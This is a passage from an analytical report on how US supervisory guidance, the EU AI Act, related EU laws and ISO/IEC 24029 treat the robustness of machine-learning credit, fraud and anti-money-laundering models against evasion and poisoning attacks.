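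The paper also suggests using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the columns that produced it, as an early warning of attack. Baviskar reports that they often shift under attack before the AUC falls much, but the paper gives no figures for this. Its more practical idea is to store attack results, confidence intervals and the cost of each threshold in files that an auditor can rerun.

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework of February 2026 is more detailed than the agencies' guidance, with 230 control objectives. An objective on robustness is more useful the more precisely it describes the test. If it said only to "test robustness", a bank could satisfy it with FraudBench's Protocol B, which found almost no valid flips on the loan records, or with the much more demanding Protocol C2.

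### Whether flexibility weakens the checks

The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and to fit examinations to each bank's risks. The Consumer Bankers Association, a bank lobby group, had asked for something similar in October 2025. In a comment to the White House science office, *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), it called the old guidance an effective foundation but argued that clarifying it would make AI easier to adopt.

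Flexibility also has a good technical justification, because required tests go out of date. If the agencies had required banks to run the gradient attack CPGD, all five networks in the Luxembourg loan experiments would have passed, yet a later attack cut the accuracy of four of them to almost zero. A bank that has passed the official test also has less reason to look for a harder one.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about AI on their own, especially concerns about agents. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to reverse policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, although her concern was cyberattacks. The effect inside a bank may matter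 more, because a validator who wants to delay a profitable model until someone has tested it for evasion now has to argue with managers who can point out that skipping the test will bring no criticism.

Examiners still ask questions, so a bank would be unwise to ignore the guidance just because it is not binding. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, an opinion piece by Harker (2026), argues that examiners have tools they can use without new rules. In June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said that AI now comes up in every bank examination and that examiners rely on existing frameworks, including model risk management. Examiners were asking about vendors, client data and whether a bank can switch a system off.

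Flexible validation rules suit card fraud better than money laundering. A bank that misses card fraud usually hears from the customer within weeks and often bears the loss, so it has its own reasons to test thoroughly. Missed laundering costs the bank nothing until an authority discovers it, and testing transactions that scored below the alert threshold creates extra work, because the bank has to report the suspicious cases it finds. Banks therefore have the least incentive to run this test, even though they would learn the most from it. The agencies could ask every large bank to explain how it estimates the laundering it misses, while leaving the method to the bank.

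The agencies could raise testing for evasion in the request for information on model risk management and banks' use of AI, which they promised in April for "the near future". As of 13 November 2026, the OCC's list of bulletins did not include it. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology. A request for information only collects views, so any new expectation that banks test for evasion would require a further decision.

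## What EU law and technical standards require

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the US guidance on model risk. Its technical requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include credit-scoring models but not most models that detect fraud or money laundering.

### Classifying four systems

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body before sale). Or the purpose stated by its provider, the company that develops it, can be one of those listed in Annex III of the Act. Having an analyst review the outputs does not change the classification.

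| System | Relevant rule | Classification | Robustness duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer for individuals | Annex III, point 5(b) | High-risk | Article 15, from 2 December 2027 |
| Payment-fraud detector | Exception in point 5(b) | Not high-risk | None under the Act |
| Bank's AML scorer | Outside points 5(b) and 6 | Not high-risk, unless it also assesses creditworthiness | None under the Act |
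| Failure predictor that can stop a machine | Article 6(1) and the Machinery Regulation | High-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs third-party assessment | Matching rules in the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |

Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The loan models that the Luxembourg group attacked would fall under it if a lender used them in the EU. A model that predicts company bankruptcy would not be covered.

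A payment-fraud detector is outside point 5(b) because it does not assess creditworthiness and because the point exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The exemption matters more for detecting fraudulent applications, like those in the BAF dataset, because a bank may check the same form for fraud and for credit risk. The European Commission would apply the exemption only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, for instance if it looks for anomalies and does not assess a person's ability or willingness to repay. This distinction is hard to draw for people who borrow without intending to repay, because lenders often call this fraud, but a model that predicts it also assesses willingness to repay.

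A fraud detector stays outside point 5(b) even if a lender later uses its output in a credit decision. But the European Commission elsewhere treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A lender that feeds a fraud score into its credit scorer should therefore at least test how the credit scorer behaves when the fraud score is wrong.

The European Commission takes the view that AML systems do not qualify for the fraud exception, because other EU law regulates AML and because AML is unrelated to financial fraud. The first reason is odd, because Recital 58 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts fraud systems "provided for by Union law", so coverage by other EU law ought to count in favour of an exemption. The Commission's view makes little difference in practice, since an AML scorer that does not assess creditworthiness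 is outside point 5(b) anyway. But the scorer can become high-risk if a bank links it to credit assessment and intends it for both purposes.

Point 6 covers certain systems that law-enforcement authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. It probably does not apply to a bank that monitors its accounts, because the bank is meeting its own legal duty and has no police powers. Under recital 59, it also does not cover financial intelligence units, the public bodies that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity, when they do administrative analysis. The same graph network would be high-risk if the police used it to pick out suspects, even though it would make the same errors.

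### When a failure predictor is a safety component

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It defines a safety function as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The European Commission's examples include detecting wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone and triggering a safe stop. A system used solely for service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

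The same truck-compressor model could therefore be classified either way, depending on how it is used. If it only adds workshop visits to a fixed inspection schedule, a missed failure leaves the driver no worse off than without the model. If the manufacturer instead replaces the fixed inspections with the model, a missed failure could leave a truck with faulty brakes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, determines which machines need third-party assessment and applies from January 2027. Its list includes safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. Whether that includes a model that stays fixed after training is debatable. The European Commission also counts listed machines whose makers may avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards, so choosing that option does not change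 the classification.

The Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says this excludes the technical obligations. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Trucks and aircraft were already in that part of the annex, so similar requirements would apply to their failure predictors through vehicle and aviation law.

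### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their life.

The provider must state the system's accuracy level and the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level and does not specify which measures to use. A credit-scoring system can have high accuracy and still miss many defaults, so a lender buying one should also ask for its recall, its false positive rate and evidence of calibration.

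For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it continues to learn in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A lender creates such a loop if it retrains its scoring model only on the borrowers it approved. A similar loop may have degraded eBay's retrained fraud detectors.

For cybersecurity, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Article 15(5) lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the protection has to be proportionate to the risks and circumstances.

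The article explicitly mentions inputs designed to cause mistakes, which suggests that it covers manipulation by loan applicants. A lender might argue that applicants are not "unauthorised" because they are allowed to fill in the form, but that reading would exclude most of the evasion attacks in the earlier experiments. The article's description of data poisoning leaves a gap for tabular foundation models, because it refers to manipulation of the training data, whereas Alparslan's attack corrupted the context rows. A provider would be unwise to rely on this distinction, because the general duty to resist manipulation still applies.

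Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both attacks and natural changes such as drift, whereas Article 15 deals with errors and faults under robustness and with deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity. A lender's data scientists and lawyers could therefore mean different things when they call a scoring model "robust".

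*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests yes-or-no compliance checks, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and tested robustness under difficult conditions. These checks are a reasonable start, but they reveal little about how strong the tests were. For example, a lender could answer yes after running LowProFool, an attack that barely affected the loan models that the CAA attack later defeated.

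Providers of credit scorers normally assess their own compliance, because among Annex III systems, the European Union currently provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric ones. A product that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. One condition is that the vendor's declaration covers the protection Article 15 requires, so ordinary software security should not be enough.

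Payment-fraud detectors and most anti-money-laundering scorers are not subject to any of this, or to the AI Act's high-risk requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

### For and against the fraud exception

Recital 58 justifies regulating credit scoring on the grounds that scores determine access to money, housing and telecommunications and can perpetuate discrimination. It offers no comparable explanation for excepting fraud detection. The best case for the exception is that banks already lose money when they miss fraud, other EU laws require them to monitor payments, and they may need to change a detector within days when a new kind of fraud appears. Detailed documentation could also help fraudsters if it leaked.

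The first objection is that the Act requires protection against adversarial examples for credit scorers but not for fraud detectors, which face more deliberate attacks. The objection is less serious for card fraud, because banks lose money when they miss it and so have their own reason to protect their detectors, but they lose little when they miss laundering.

Discrimination is a stronger objection to the exception for fraud detection. A false fraud alert can deny someone an account or a payment, just as a low credit score can deny them a loan. The best models on the BAF data wrongly flagged older applicants far more often than younger ones. Recital 58 cites this kind of harm as a reason to regulate credit scoring, and fraud losses give banks no incentive to fix it. A narrower exception could let banks update detectors quickly while requiring them to measure false alerts by group.

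The Act also treats insurers differently, because point 5(c), on life and health insurance, has no fraud exception. The European Commission concludes that an insurer's risk model stays high-risk even if it includes a fraud feature, though point 5(c) would not cover a separate fraud system.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for safety components in regulated products. The European Union postponed both dates, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

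- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including credit scorers
- 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products

Systems already in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit scorer in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, banks have an incentive not to retrain old models, even as customers and the economy change.

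Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the consultation on the classification guidelines ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not law, but authorities will probably start from them, so a bank that classifies a system differently needs to document its reasons.

### Duties from other laws

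Fraud and AML models still have to comply with several other EU laws:

- The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to manage and test their IT systems, report major incidents and control the risks from suppliers, which includes the systems that run fraud and AML models.
- Payment law requires banks to monitor transactions for fraud. A bank that wants to skip strong customer authentication on low-risk remote card payments of up to €100 must keep its fraud rate on remote card payments at or below 0.13% by value, a limit that counts missed fraud but not honest payments it declined.
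- AML law requires banks to monitor customers and report suspicions. From July 2027, a new regulation also requires meaningful human intervention in AI-based decisions to refuse or end a customer relationship, so the café owner from the first section could ask for an explanation and challenge the closure of the account.
- The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a vendor's fraud score.

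None of these laws sets a test for adversarial examples. The payment limit comes closest to measuring performance under attack, because the fraud rate rises when real fraudsters succeed. But a bank can also meet the limit by declining a larger number of legitimate payments.

### Testing with ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, describes three groups of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove a property over a defined range of inputs, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods in more detail. Its criteria include stability and sensitivity.

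Suppose a lender wants to know whether errors of up to 2% in stated income affect its credit scorer. It could use all three kinds of method:

1. For a statistical test, it changes the incomes in 10,000 past applications at random within the limit. If 120 decisions change, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% range of about 1.0% to 1.4%.
2. For a formal test, it tries to prove that no income within the limit changes a particular decision.
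3. For an empirical test, it runs the scorer alongside the existing process for a few months, and loan officers examine the cases where the two disagree.

The formal test needs extra care with tabular data because one column can depend on another. For a loan of €24,000 and an income of €40,000, the income can range from €39,200 to €40,800, and the ratio of loan to income from 0.588 to 0.612. If the proof treats the two columns as independent, it also covers an income of €40,800 with a ratio of 0.612, which would mean a loan of about €24,980 instead of €24,000. The lender can avoid this by making the verifier calculate the ratio from the income. Categories and other relations between columns need similar choices, as in the earlier proofs for card payments.

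The series helps a bank plan and describe its tests, but it does not set a pass mark or list realistic changes for each column. It is written for neural networks. Its statistical and empirical methods work just as well on boosted trees, but formal proofs for trees need different tools.

### The European harmonised standards

Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Following ISO/IEC 24029 does not by itself give a company this presumption.

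The Commission originally asked for the standards, which include ones on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, adopted measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. In July 2026 the European Union still cited their delay as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. Makers of AI-enabled machines may use the AI Act's harmonised standards until equivalent ones exist under the Machinery Regulation.

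If the robustness standard leaves the details of attack tests to the provider, two credit scorers could both comply after tests of very different strength.
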